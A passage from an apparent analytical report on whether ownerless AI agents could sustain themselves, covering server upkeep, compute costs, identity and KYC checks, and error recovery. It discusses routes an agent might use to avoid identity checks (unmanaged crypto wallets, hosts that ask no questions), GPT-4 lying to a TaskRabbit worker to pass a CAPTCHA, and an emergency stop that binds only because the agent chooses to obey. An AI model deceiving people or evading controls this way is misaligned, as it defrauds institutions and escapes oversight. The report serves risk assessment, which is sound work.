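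The pass rate underestimates how often an agent could simply get its model running, because the agent could install vLLM, a free inference server that almost all the runs ended up using, and leave the settings alone. But the test was also too easy in some ways, since the researchers had already installed the drivers and downloaded the weights. The main model had only about seven billion parameters and fitted on one processor. The test did not cover splitting a model across several processors, which very large models require. Even switching to another small model could lower the pass rate. GPT-5.4 passed 10 of 12 runs with the usual model but only 5 of 12 with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has a different design.

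### Keeping the service up

An agent also has to fix servers when they break. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents full administrator rights and usually 30 minutes to deal with problems such as a crashed database machine, a failing group of disks or a storage system that nobody had set up yet. Eighteen combinations of model and scaffold each attempted 12 tasks three times. The best, Fable 5 in Claude Code, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly.

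Gao and colleagues checked separately whether the repair worked, whether it survived a restart and whether the agent had tidied up. Across all the agents, 91.5 percent of the checks on the repair itself passed, compared with 80.9 percent of those on lasting effects and 38.9 percent of those on tidying up. The last figure comes from only two tasks and partly reflects agents that restored a service without marking the incident as closed. A self-sustaining agent could tolerate that omission, but a repair that disappears at the next restart is a bigger problem because hosts sometimes restart machines without asking.

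Some agents also did damage while looking for the fault. In one task, the most recent data survived only in a database's log file, and opening the database before copying the log could destroy that data. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once. An agent that kept its own memory in such a database could lose track of its accounts, debts and unfinished jobs.

An agent must notice a fault before it can repair it. In *DevOps-Gym* (2026), the best agent succeeded on 51.85 percent of tasks in building and configuring software but on only 20.56 percent of those in monitoring it. The models in FDE-Bench did much better at setting up automatic alerts, averaging 73.1 percent on health-monitoring tasks. The models and tasks differ, but together the results suggest that an agent that is bad at spotting trouble can write a simple program to detect it.

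The agent's own software may be the weak point. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examined how developers package agents in containers. Of the systems that need to keep information permanently, 37 percent lose it on an ordinary restart. Of those that run work in the background, 88.5 percent include no way to resume a job after an interruption. These faults come from how people built the software, and an agent that can program could fix many of them by saving its notes to disk, provided it found them before the first restart.

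Agents can also slow down when nothing is wrong with the machine. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that a coding agent run for tens of hours did less after the first few and often fell into idle loops. Restarting its session every hour helped. The software warned the agent five minutes before each restart so that it could update its notes, and whenever the agent said it had finished, an automatic message told it to carry on. A timer can do all of this, so it doesn't count as human help.

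*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies a system that links OpenClaw to various language models and had run on one Mac since early March 2026. By 11 June it had about 40 scheduled jobs, eight model providers and 22 published incident reports, or roughly three every two weeks. A self-sustaining agent could be much simpler, which would leave less to go wrong. But this system had a human operator, with Claude as a collaborator, so its continued operation doesn't show that the software could have recovered from those incidents alone.

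### What it costs to run a large model

Suppose an agent has the weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter. The weights take up 525 gigabytes. Seven 80-gigabyte processors could just hold them, but the inference server also needs memory for the text it is processing and usually divides a model among two, four or eight processors. So eight is a realistic minimum, which leaves 115 gigabytes free.

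Running eight processors for 24 hours costs 192 (8 × 24) times the hourly price of one processor. That price varies between hosts and changes often. The prices in this table are assumptions chosen to show the range of possible bills, and exclude storage and network charges.

| Assumed price per processor-hour | Cost per day | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $192 | $5,760 |
| $2 | $384 | $11,520 |
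| $4 | $768 | $23,040 |

At $2 an hour, the $70 that Pip reportedly earned on iLands would keep eight processors running for a little over four hours.

For a single agent, paying for a model per token is usually much cheaper than renting processors to run one. An average agent on iLands needs only 23 cents a day. The AI bill for Luna's shop was about $133 a day, as was the average for the seven agents that tried to start businesses. At that rate, renting eight processors would save money only if each cost less than about 69 cents an hour. Saul, an agent that tried to promote an iPhone app, probably used about $347.50 worth of tokens in one very busy day. Even on that day, renting eight processors would have saved money only if each cost less than $1.81 an hour.

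Those agents mostly used expensive closed models, but an open-weight model can cost much less. Gao and colleagues estimate that all 36 attempts at their server tasks cost about $1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $57.82 with Fable 5. DeepSeek V4 Flash was much less reliable, completing 17 attempts perfectly while Fable 5 completed 28. But an agent could rent it for a long time for what the eight processors cost in a day.

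Model providers can charge so little partly because they serve many customers on the same processors. In *InferenceBench*, vLLM with its default settings handled 48.7 times as many requests per second as a basic setup when up to 64 arrived together. With one request at a time, it produced text only 2.25 times as fast. An agent working alone would leave most of that capacity unused. It could use more by running dozens of copies of itself on the same machine, if they all had useful work to do.

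An agent must also switch off what it no longer needs. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* identified 22 agent systems that create temporary computing environments or other billable resources. In 14 of them, a sudden stop leaves those resources running because the software releases them only during an orderly shutdown or not at all. Forgetting the eight-processor machine would add another $384 a day to the bill.

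By default, an agent can spend $100 a month with each provider through Stripe, which could cover a small server and a rented model. The same amount would rent eight processors at $2 an hour each for six and a quarter hours.

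## Passing identity checks

The $100 a month that an agent can spend through Stripe comes from a person whose identity Stripe has already checked. An agent without an owner would have to become the customer itself, which usually means passing a know-your-customer (KYC) check. This check establishes which person or company is opening an account, so that someone is answerable for how the account is used. Three other checks are easy to confuse with it.

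| Check | What the company wants to know | What an agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bot check, such as a CAPTCHA puzzle | Is this visitor a person? | Skill at puzzles, or a browser that looks like a person's |
| KYC | Who is opening the account? | A legal identity that agrees with official records |
| Login | Is this the customer who opened the account? | A password, key or code |
| Agent identification | Whom does this software act for? | A verified person who will answer for it |

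*US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) describes agents logging in to existing accounts whose holders had already passed KYC. The case therefore concerns login and isn't evidence that an agent can open an account of its own. Banks still have reason to worry, because their fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer, as two industry leaders told a conference covered in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026).

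An agent can also have an account but be unable to log in. Bottleneck Labs opened a bank account for Saul, the agent that tried to promote an iPhone app. Saul couldn't authorise a bank transfer through Stripe because Stripe's form required the bank login details, and Saul had only the bank's API keys.

### What a full check consists of

Opening a bank account remotely can take a few minutes. According to Business Standard's *How generative AI is weakening digital trust in financial services sector*, the customer uploads an identity document and records a selfie or a short video. The bank checks the document for signs of forgery, then compares the customer's face with the photograph on the document and runs a liveness test to check whether a living person is in front of the camera.

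The customer doesn't see most of the remaining work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the steps in *Identity Proofing Requirements*, its standard for government services. The provider has to compare the applicant's details with authoritative or credible records and confirm that the person isn't dead. Knowing someone's Social Security number doesn't count as evidence of identity. NIST also requires defences against bots, and recommends checking how long the applicant's phone or email account has existed, whether the postal address is a known virtual mailbox, and whether the same device has enrolled before.

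These background checks are a problem even for an agent that tells the truth. Its email address is probably new, it has no home, and it connects from a rented server. A person like this would also attract suspicion, but could usually clear it up by talking to staff and showing a passport.

Monitoring continues after the account opens. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets the global standard against money laundering, lists warning signs in *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025). They include withdrawals straight after deposits, rapid payments to newly opened accounts, several customers on one device, and an internet address that doesn't fit the customer's profile. An honest agent that passes its income straight to a host and a model provider could be flagged for its quick withdrawals, and copies sharing a server could be flagged as several customers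 on one device.

FATF describes a case in which a bank's monitoring caught a customer it had already accepted. The bank noticed odd volumes and timings in a company's payments and asked for photographs of the company's premises. Software found that the background in the photographs closely resembled a forged picture from an earlier high-risk customer, and the bank concluded that the business was probably fictitious.

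### Who has to check customers

FATF's recommendations, which countries put into their own laws, cover banks and other financial institutions, cryptocurrency exchanges, and some businesses outside finance, such as casinos and law firms. They also cover payment companies, so to accept card payments, an agent needs an account with a firm that identifies its sellers. Freelance marketplaces have reasons to check identities too, because they pay out money and their clients want to know whom they are hiring.

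Registering a company would not get an AI agent past identity checks. A company can hold a bank account, but the bank must also identify the people who own or control the company.

### The law on renting computers

Most server companies outside China decide for themselves how much identifying information to ask customers for. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Each provider would need a written programme for doing so, which the law firm Blank Rome likens to the customer information that banks keep. Providers would record each foreign customer's name, address, phone number and means of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet, along with the time and IP address of every visit.

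The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected on privacy grounds. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* points out that providers could identify foreign customers only by asking Americans for proof as well. The proposal would therefore have affected nearly every customer. It appears to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025.

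A narrower US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), companies need a licence to supply advanced chips that they know will give customers from China and certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers. If it can't or won't provide enough information, they must treat that as a warning sign.

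The rule's threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each. The eight processors an agent would need for a very large open-weight model come to about 1 percent of that threshold. An agent renting a small ordinary server would be even further below it.

The rule could still lead hosts to ask customers more questions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that suppliers and operators may need to know about their customers' customers, because restricted companies can rent through intermediaries. If a data centre started asking all its customers who owns them, an agent without an owner couldn't answer.

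Before this rule, the department advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department had also supported a bill to give it clearer authority. The House of Representatives passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it still needed Senate approval. The rule may therefore be open to legal challenge.

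China's law is much stricter. Its Cybersecurity Law makes companies collect real identity information from people who sign up for network access or register a domain. The big Chinese cloud companies also ask for real-name verification before renting out a server on the mainland. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires domain registries and registrars to verify who registers a name, but doesn't require the same of companies that rent out servers.

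### Proving that one is human

In the best-known example of an AI facing an identity check, an early version of GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA during testing by ARC Evals in early 2023. The model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker provided the solution.

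Researchers operated the website for the model, though people often tell this as a story about an AI escaping its limits. The result was still important because the model made up the excuse itself. The same trick wouldn't work for KYC checks. Anyone can solve a puzzle for someone else, but a worker who showed a bank his passport and face would be opening an account in his own name, and could keep the money.

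By 2025 agents could solve many CAPTCHA puzzles themselves. In Open CaptchaWorld, a benchmark from May 2025, the best agent solved 40 percent and people solved 93.3 percent. In November, the company Roundtable tested three models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which asks visitors to pick out pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 percent and GPT-5 28 percent. If a site allowed three independent tries, an agent with a 60 percent success rate would get through 94 percent of the time. Much stronger models have come out since, so picture puzzles are probably a weaker obstacle now than they were in these tests.

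Websites have been moving away from puzzles, though. In 2026, Cloudflare's Turnstile stopped Saul from posting on a patients' forum. Turnstile usually checks the visitor's browser and behaviour without setting a puzzle, so better image recognition doesn't help. Saul got its message onto the forum by asking a person to post it, just as GPT-4 had got past its CAPTCHA by asking a person to solve it.

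### The staged identity check

AISI includes a know-your-customer (KYC) check in RepliBench because an agent would need to pass one to use financial services. AISI's trends report gives no separate score for this task. Leading models have good results at obtaining money and computing power, but a model could do well on the other tasks and still fail the identity check.

A staged check can test whether a model understands what the form requires, puts together a consistent application and responds sensibly to follow-up requests. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the application would pass a check against government records, or whether a bank would still be satisfied with the customer three months later, and these are the harder parts of the problem. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't easily judge how closely the staged check resembles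 a bank's.

AISI runs each task ten times per model and averages the results, so one failure has no effect on the next attempt. But an agent that fails a real application might find the next one harder, because NIST recommends that providers look up earlier suspected fraud linked to an applicant or device.

### Identities made with AI

Official bodies have more evidence about people who use AI to deceive identity checks than about AI agents that do so on their own. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crime unit issued an alert, FinCEN (2024), on fraud that uses AI-made media against financial institutions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024), banks had filed a growing number of reports of suspected deepfakes, often involving altered or invented identity documents. The rise could reflect more attempts,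 better detection or both, and the reports exclude forgeries that nobody noticed.

FATF has evidence that some attempts succeed. In one unnamed country, criminals combined details from stolen documents with their own to make "hybrid" identities, then used them to open bank accounts and got past facial recognition. FATF gives no success rate. Both the criminals and the stolen documents were real, which matters for an agent because an account that depends on a victim's identity is at risk as soon as the victim notices. NIST requires identity providers to give victims a way to report the misuse.

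The regional security chief of Check Point, a security company, made a stronger claim. He or she told Business Standard that identity has become "a broken trust anchor", and that trained experts recognised AI-generated faces only 41 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the public. Both groups seem to do worse than they would by flipping a coin, which is alarming, but the figures are much weaker evidence about banks, which also use software, official records and monitoring. Check Point sells security products, so it benefits when customers think their defences are inadequate.

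NIST's latest identity guidelines add controls against deepfakes and other forged media, and FATF reports that one unnamed country encourages banks to use stronger liveness tests. FATF also discusses agents that would launder money with little human oversight, but presents them as a potential risk. None of its documented cases involves an agent that set out to open an account for itself.

### What happened in the open world

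The agents in the business trials never faced identity checks, because people dealt with them before the trials began. Running Unattended reports that its agent relies on the owner for the bank-side steps, and its rules forbid the agent from using fake personas or pretending that a human runs the business. An agent that follows those rules can't pass a check designed for people, however capable it is.

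The person who passes the check also keeps a good deal of control over the agent. Running Unattended has an emergency stop, a file named STOP, but the agent concedes that in the cloud this works only because it chooses to obey. It says the limits that actually bind it are the $100 cap on the prepaid card and the narrow permissions of its keys. Both exist because the agent has to go through a person to deal with the bank.

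Agents opened accounts where nobody asked for proof of identity. Saul, for example, signed up with a user-testing service without help. An email address and a means of payment are enough to open accounts on a large part of the internet. But Bottleneck Labs had supplied the email address, the bank account and a virtual Visa card.

No trial has shown that an agent can pass a real KYC check unaided. Responsible researchers are unlikely to run one, because an agent has no legal identity and could pass only by committing fraud. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weak evidence about how well a current model could deceive a bank if someone, or the agent itself, decided to try.

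### A lasting barrier or a filter with gaps?

There is a good argument that identity checks, unlike some other obstacles, will remain an obstacle as models improve, because the problem is an agent's legal status. A more capable model still has no date of birth and can't appear in a government register. Only a change in the law could give it a legal identity of its own. An agent that borrows or invents an identity has to keep up the deception for as long as it uses the account.

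Monitoring makes that last requirement harder to meet. Suppose an account has a 5 percent chance each month of a review that the agent can't survive. The account then has a 54 percent chance of lasting a year. If the agent needs three such accounts, for banking, hosting and its model, and the reviews are independent, it has only a 16 percent chance of keeping all three for a year. The 5 percent is invented, but even a modest monthly risk adds up over time.

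The opposing argument is that an agent can avoid the strictest checks because it needs only one workable route, and some routes require very little identification. Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without applying to a company, and Automaton starts out with one. Regulators know about this gap. *FATF Publications* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Law, passes on a FATF warning about stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value) kept in wallets that no company manages. Hosts in most countries have no general duty to identify small customers, and some accept cryptocurrency.

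Each argument is right about a different part of the agent's finances. Identity checks are easiest to avoid when the agent is spending money. With a funded wallet, it could probably rent a small server and a model without proving who it is, though only from providers that allow this. Earning money is harder because clients generally pay by card or through a marketplace, and both involve a company that identifies the seller. An agent that could only accept cryptocurrency would lose most of its potential customers, and agents already struggle to find buyers.

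Contest prizes and trading profits paid in cryptocurrency, and mining on someone else's processors, avoid identity checks. So the checks may do more to keep agents out of ordinary work than out of less desirable ways of making money. They also limit the scale at which an agent can operate. A few dollars a month may attract no attention, but an agent that needs thousands for its own processors has to deal with larger companies and payments, where checks are more common.

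### Identifying the person behind an agent

Companies that want business from AI assistants can't block all software, and several are developing ways to recognise an agent and find out whom it works for. Help Net Security's *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity* (2026) describes a product from Sumsub, an identity-checking company, that detects automated visitors, estimates the risk, and links their activity to a person who has passed an identity check. In riskier cases, such as opening an account, changing who controls it or making a large payout, Sumsub can demand a liveness test from that person.

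Sumsub says it verifies the humans behind agents because it doesn't want to trust the agents themselves. The payments industry seems to be moving the same way. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce Pushes ‘Know Your Human’ Into Verification Processes* describes a shift from "know your agent" to "know your human". The system Cloudflare built with Stripe also relies on a human, since the agent's right to spend comes from a logged-in user.

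These schemes remove the barrier for assistants but not for agents with no owner, and could even raise it for those agents. At present, website operators have to guess whether automated traffic is welcome. Once most legitimate agents can name a verified person, operators can block the rest without losing much business.

The remaining weakness is that an agent whose owner has forgotten it can keep using the earlier approval until the company checks for the owner again, for example with a liveness test before a large payout. Sumsub applies extra checks only when it judges them necessary, to avoid inconveniencing legitimate customers. Its announcement gives no figures on how often it applies them or how often the system makes mistakes.

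## Recovering from errors

An agent that has money, a server and working accounts will still make mistakes, and it has no owner to fix them. Recovery means noticing that a step has failed and returning to a state from which the agent can finish the task. In tests from 2025 and 2026, agents repaired many errors whose effects they could see at once, but far fewer of the errors that left something wrong without producing an error message.

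### Retrying, recovering and being consistent

Suppose an agent pays its hosting bill and the connection drops before the host confirms the payment. Retrying works if the first payment failed, but it pays the bill twice if the first one went through. Recovering from an error therefore includes finding out what the first attempt did, which retrying alone doesn't do.

Scaffolds can automate some retries. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a study of what agents do after a tool fails, gives several examples, including a plugin for Google's agent toolkit that retries a failed tool up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on the failure. Such a handler starts only when a tool reports a failure, so it would miss a payment that went through to the wrong supplier.

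In their test of installing research software, Wang and colleagues also classified what agents did after a command failed. Some agents read the logs or documentation, and some tried a different command. Others kept waiting for a command that had timed out, repeated the failed command unchanged, or gave up. If the fault is permanent, only reading the logs or documentation or trying a different command is likely to help.

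An agent's error rate also doesn't show how well it recovers, since even an agent that rarely makes mistakes may be unable to repair them. Recovery differs from consistency too, which means getting the same result each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency by running each task several times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists recoverability separately from consistency, as something to test in any system that acts on the outside world or keeps a memory.

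### One success or success every time

Tests that count a task as passed if any attempt succeeds are a poor guide to jobs that an agent must get right every time. An agent that succeeds with probability p on each of k independent tries has a p^k chance of succeeding on all of them. At p = 0.8 and k = 4, that chance is 41 percent, while the chance of at least one success is 99.8 percent. An agent that has to pay its hosting provider every month must either succeed every time or fix the payments that fail.

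An AI model's repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. METR (formerly ARC Evals) runs each model several times on each of its test tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of these runs in which a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts were independent, that figure would have been about 60 percent.

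METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50 percent. In four tries at a randomly chosen task, it would then have about a 35 percent chance of succeeding every time and a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If each try instead had an independent 50 percent chance of success, whatever the task, those chances would be 6 percent and 94 percent.

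An agent's attempts at the same job are not independent, so extra tries help less than they otherwise would, and repeating a job it has already mastered is safer. An agent that could stick to such jobs would need to recover from errors less often.

### How small error rates add up

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p and any single error ruins the task, an agent gets through n steps with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, it gets through 500 steps only 0.7 percent of the time.

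Now suppose the agent repairs a share r of its errors. A step turns out well if it succeeds at first, with probability p, or if it fails and the agent repairs it, with probability (1 − p)r. So the reliability per step becomes

q = p + (1 − p)r = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

and the probability of finishing is q^n. With r = 0.9, the reliability per step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, and the agent finishes 500 steps about 61 percent of the time.

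*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to a chosen level s. Without repairs, that number is about ln(s) ÷ ln(p). The last column below uses q in place of p.

| Share of errors repaired | Reliability per step | Success over 500 steps | Steps before success falls to 50% |
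|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 50% | 99.5% | 8% | 138 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 61% | 693 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 95% | 6,931 |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many. Repairing only half helps much less than it sounds, because an agent that makes five errors in 500 steps still has to repair all five.

An agent that took 500 steps a day would take 15,000 in a month. Even if it repaired 99 percent of its errors, it would have only a 22 percent chance of getting through the month without an unrepaired error. But a month of business consists of many tasks. A ruined job may cost the agent one fee, and some mistakes do no harm. The formula overstates the risk from such mistakes. It fits best where one mistake can end the business, such as losing the key to the wallet that holds the agent's money.

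### When one mistake affects the next

The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky. If some tasks are easier than others, average success on long tasks is higher than the average error rate implies. Suppose the reliability per step is 99.9 percent on half the tasks and 98.1 percent on the other half, for an average of 99 percent. Applied to that average, the formula gives a success rate of 0.7 percent on 500-step tasks, but the agent would complete about 30 percent of them, nearly all from the easier half.

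Errors can also make further errors more likely, which lowers the success rate. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It didn't need to plan or know anything else. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

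The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect at that turn when the whole history was correct, so the conversation's length wasn't their main problem, but they still got worse when the history contained mistakes. The researchers attribute this to models being trained to continue a text in the most likely way, since a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

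Thinking models, which reason in writing before they answer, didn't have this weakness. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Most leading models now work this way, so the effect is probably weaker in the agents of 2026. But Sinha and colleagues found signs of it in more realistic agent tests, and models got no credit in their main test for correcting themselves.

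Removing old answers from the conversation also helped models that don't reason before answering. Asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. An agent can clear its history by starting a new session from short notes, like the coding agent that worked better when its software restarted it every hour. This won't help if the notes contain the mistake.

### What reliability costs in task length

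METR's time horizons show how much shorter a task has to be for an agent to do it dependably. METR records how long skilled people take on more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve relating this time to an agent's success rate. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard tasks are for people, not how long an agent can work alone.

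On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. This gap is unusually large compared with those in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method. The models in that paper had 50 percent horizons four to six times as long as their 80 percent horizons. Requiring four successes out of four has a smaller effect than might be expected. Zhao cites an estimate that it shortens the 50 percent horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, because repeated runs tend to have the same outcome.

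Later models have much longer horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours at 50 percent success, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As models solve more of the tasks, the results also depend more on how the analyst fits the curve. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, the 50 percent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of earlier models changed less.

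These horizons were measured mostly on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026), summarizing the method's limits, puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower, partly because models see the screen poorly. An agent that can rent its servers through a command line therefore has an advantage over one that has to click through websites.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works on a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, suggested that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time would then be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. Ord withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents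 Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that the risk falls over time. If so, an agent that got through its first hours without failing would have a better chance of getting through the next ones.

Zhao shows that the curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and both kinds have a constant risk of failure per minute. Agents succeed at short tasks of both kinds, but nearly all their successes on long tasks are on easy ones, so the average curve flattens as if the risk were falling. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. For five leading models on METR's older tasks, these runs are evidence against a falling risk. On the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and the data can't confirm some of Zhao's assumptions.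 So there is no good evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail simply because it has run for a long time.

For routine work such as paying bills, an agent needs closer to 99 percent reliability on short tasks, and measurements are weakest at that level. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99 percent horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

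### How many errors agents repair

A mistake affects an agent's time horizon only if it ruins the task, so time horizons don't measure how often agents repair their mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, looked for repairs in recordings of 1,259 agent runs. Two AI models marked the errors and three researchers checked every one. Without outside help, the agents corrected 54.8 percent of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8 percent on web tasks, usually within two or three steps.

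In at least one model family, the newer model repaired more of its errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6 percent of its errors on desktop tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9 percent. Both models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may repair more.

The agents completed 60.0 percent of the tasks on which they repaired every error, 18.0 percent of those on which they repaired only some, and 20.6 percent of those on which they repaired none. Partial repair may still help, because an agent that repaired only some of its errors must have made at least two, so it was often on a harder task. Some errors did not matter, since the agents completed some tasks without repairing any of their errors.

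Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from correcting an error. After correcting one, agents corrected 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type in that run, compared with 47.5 percent of later errors of a different type. But some types of error may just be easier to correct, in which case an agent that fixes one will tend to fix the next without learning anything.

Two other tests put agents into a situation that has already gone wrong, and their results are much lower.

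In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had six agents carry out long jobs across several desktop applications and collected 619 failures. For each failure, the researchers found the decision that caused it, repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, and recreated the computer's state 0 to 25 steps after that decision. The agent received the history of its failed run, with no warning, and could take up to 100 more steps.

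GPT-5.5 did best, finishing 25.5 percent of the jobs in at least one of three attempts from its best starting point. Claude Opus 4.8 never exceeded 7.7 percent, and the three smaller open-source agents never exceeded 6.4 percent. The number of cases falls from 602 at the earliest starting point to 231 at the latest, so differences between starting points may be partly due to chance.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that ten models had made in simulated customer service, sequences of user requests, and everyday apps. Each error had changed something that still needed repair. Twelve models then took over right after an error, usually one made by a different model. For a complete recovery, a model had to undo the error, finish the task and, where there was a simulated customer, tell that customer what had gone wrong. Without help, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol,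 recovered completely 16 percent of the time and undid the error 21 percent of the time. The second figure is more relevant to an agent that often has nobody to tell. No other model undid more than 3 percent of the errors.

The three studies differ most in which errors they include.

| | Duan and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Dokme and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors included | All that the annotators found | Only those that had led to failure | Only those that had left something to repair |
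| Starting point | The agent's own run, uninterrupted | The agent's own failed run | Usually another model's run |
| Best or overall result | 54.8% repaired on desktop tasks, 32.8% on web tasks | 25.5% of jobs finished in at least one of three tries | 16% complete recovery unaided |

The first study counts errors such as typing into the wrong box, which the agent can see in the next screenshot. The second study leaves out every error that the agent fixed in time. Neither 54.8 nor 16 percent is therefore a fair value for r across all of an agent's mistakes. With the earlier example of 99 percent reliability per step, they would give success rates over 500 steps of about 10 percent and 1.5 percent, both far below the 61 percent for an agent that repairs nine errors in ten.

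### Visible and silent errors

A failed command returns an error message, so the agent knows straight away that something is wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared records of failed runs and found that later models were much better than an early version of GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. Still, a visible fault can be serious. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites a test called AgentChaos, in which disrupting the connection between an agent and its model cut success rates by as much as 50 percentage points.

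In a silent error, every step appears to work. One agent in Dokme and colleagues' test turned on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a message confirming success. An agent running a business might similarly record stock that never arrived or believe that a customer has paid when they haven't. Claudius made this kind of error in Anthropic's office shop when it made up a payment account.

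In the failures that Hu and colleagues examined, only 19.1 percent of the original mistakes were in carrying out an action, such as a wrong click. Planning and perception errors accounted for 57.3 percent, and wrong decisions about when to stop accounted for 23.5 percent. Evidence of a mistake appeared a median of 17 steps after the mistake itself, and in 60 percent of cases it first appeared at the last step. Kimi-K3, for example, had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order but failed to open the order history at step 3. It carried on and reported at step 43 that it had finished.

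Agents in this test recognised the earlier mistake at most 44 percent of the time. When they did, 15.6 percent of their attempts succeeded, compared with 12.2 percent when they didn't. Many agents named the problem but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

Most of the twelve models that Dokme and colleagues tested on customer service tasks seem to have trouble working out what a mistake did and how to undo it, even when they know where it is. Without help, the models together corrected 9 errors in 455 attempts. They corrected 11 when told that an error existed, and 14 when told exactly which action was wrong. When the researchers also explained what had changed and how to repair it, the models corrected 54.

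An agent can finish a task without correcting an earlier error. In the simulated apps, 40 of 84 successful attempts left the original error in place, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained. A benchmark that checks only the final result would count all 40 as successes, but a self-sustaining agent would have to cover the cost of any duplicate payment itself.

The researchers proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to undo with the available tools. The agent can protect against these only by taking precautions, such as backing up a database before changing it or sending a small test payment before a large one.

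If agents already repair most of their visible errors, more progress on those won't make long runs much more reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes an error on 1 percent of its steps and that half of these errors are visible. If it repairs 95 percent of the visible errors but only 20 percent of the silent ones, it would finish a 500-step run 12 percent of the time. Repairing every visible error would raise this only to 13 percent, while repairing 60 percent of the silent errors instead would raise it to 32 percent.

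An agent can detect some silent errors with ordinary bookkeeping. A short program could compare the bank balance with the agent's own accounts every night and raise an alarm if they differ. This would catch a duplicate payment within a day, but not a badly chosen product or a misunderstood request, because the agent has no independent record to compare those with.

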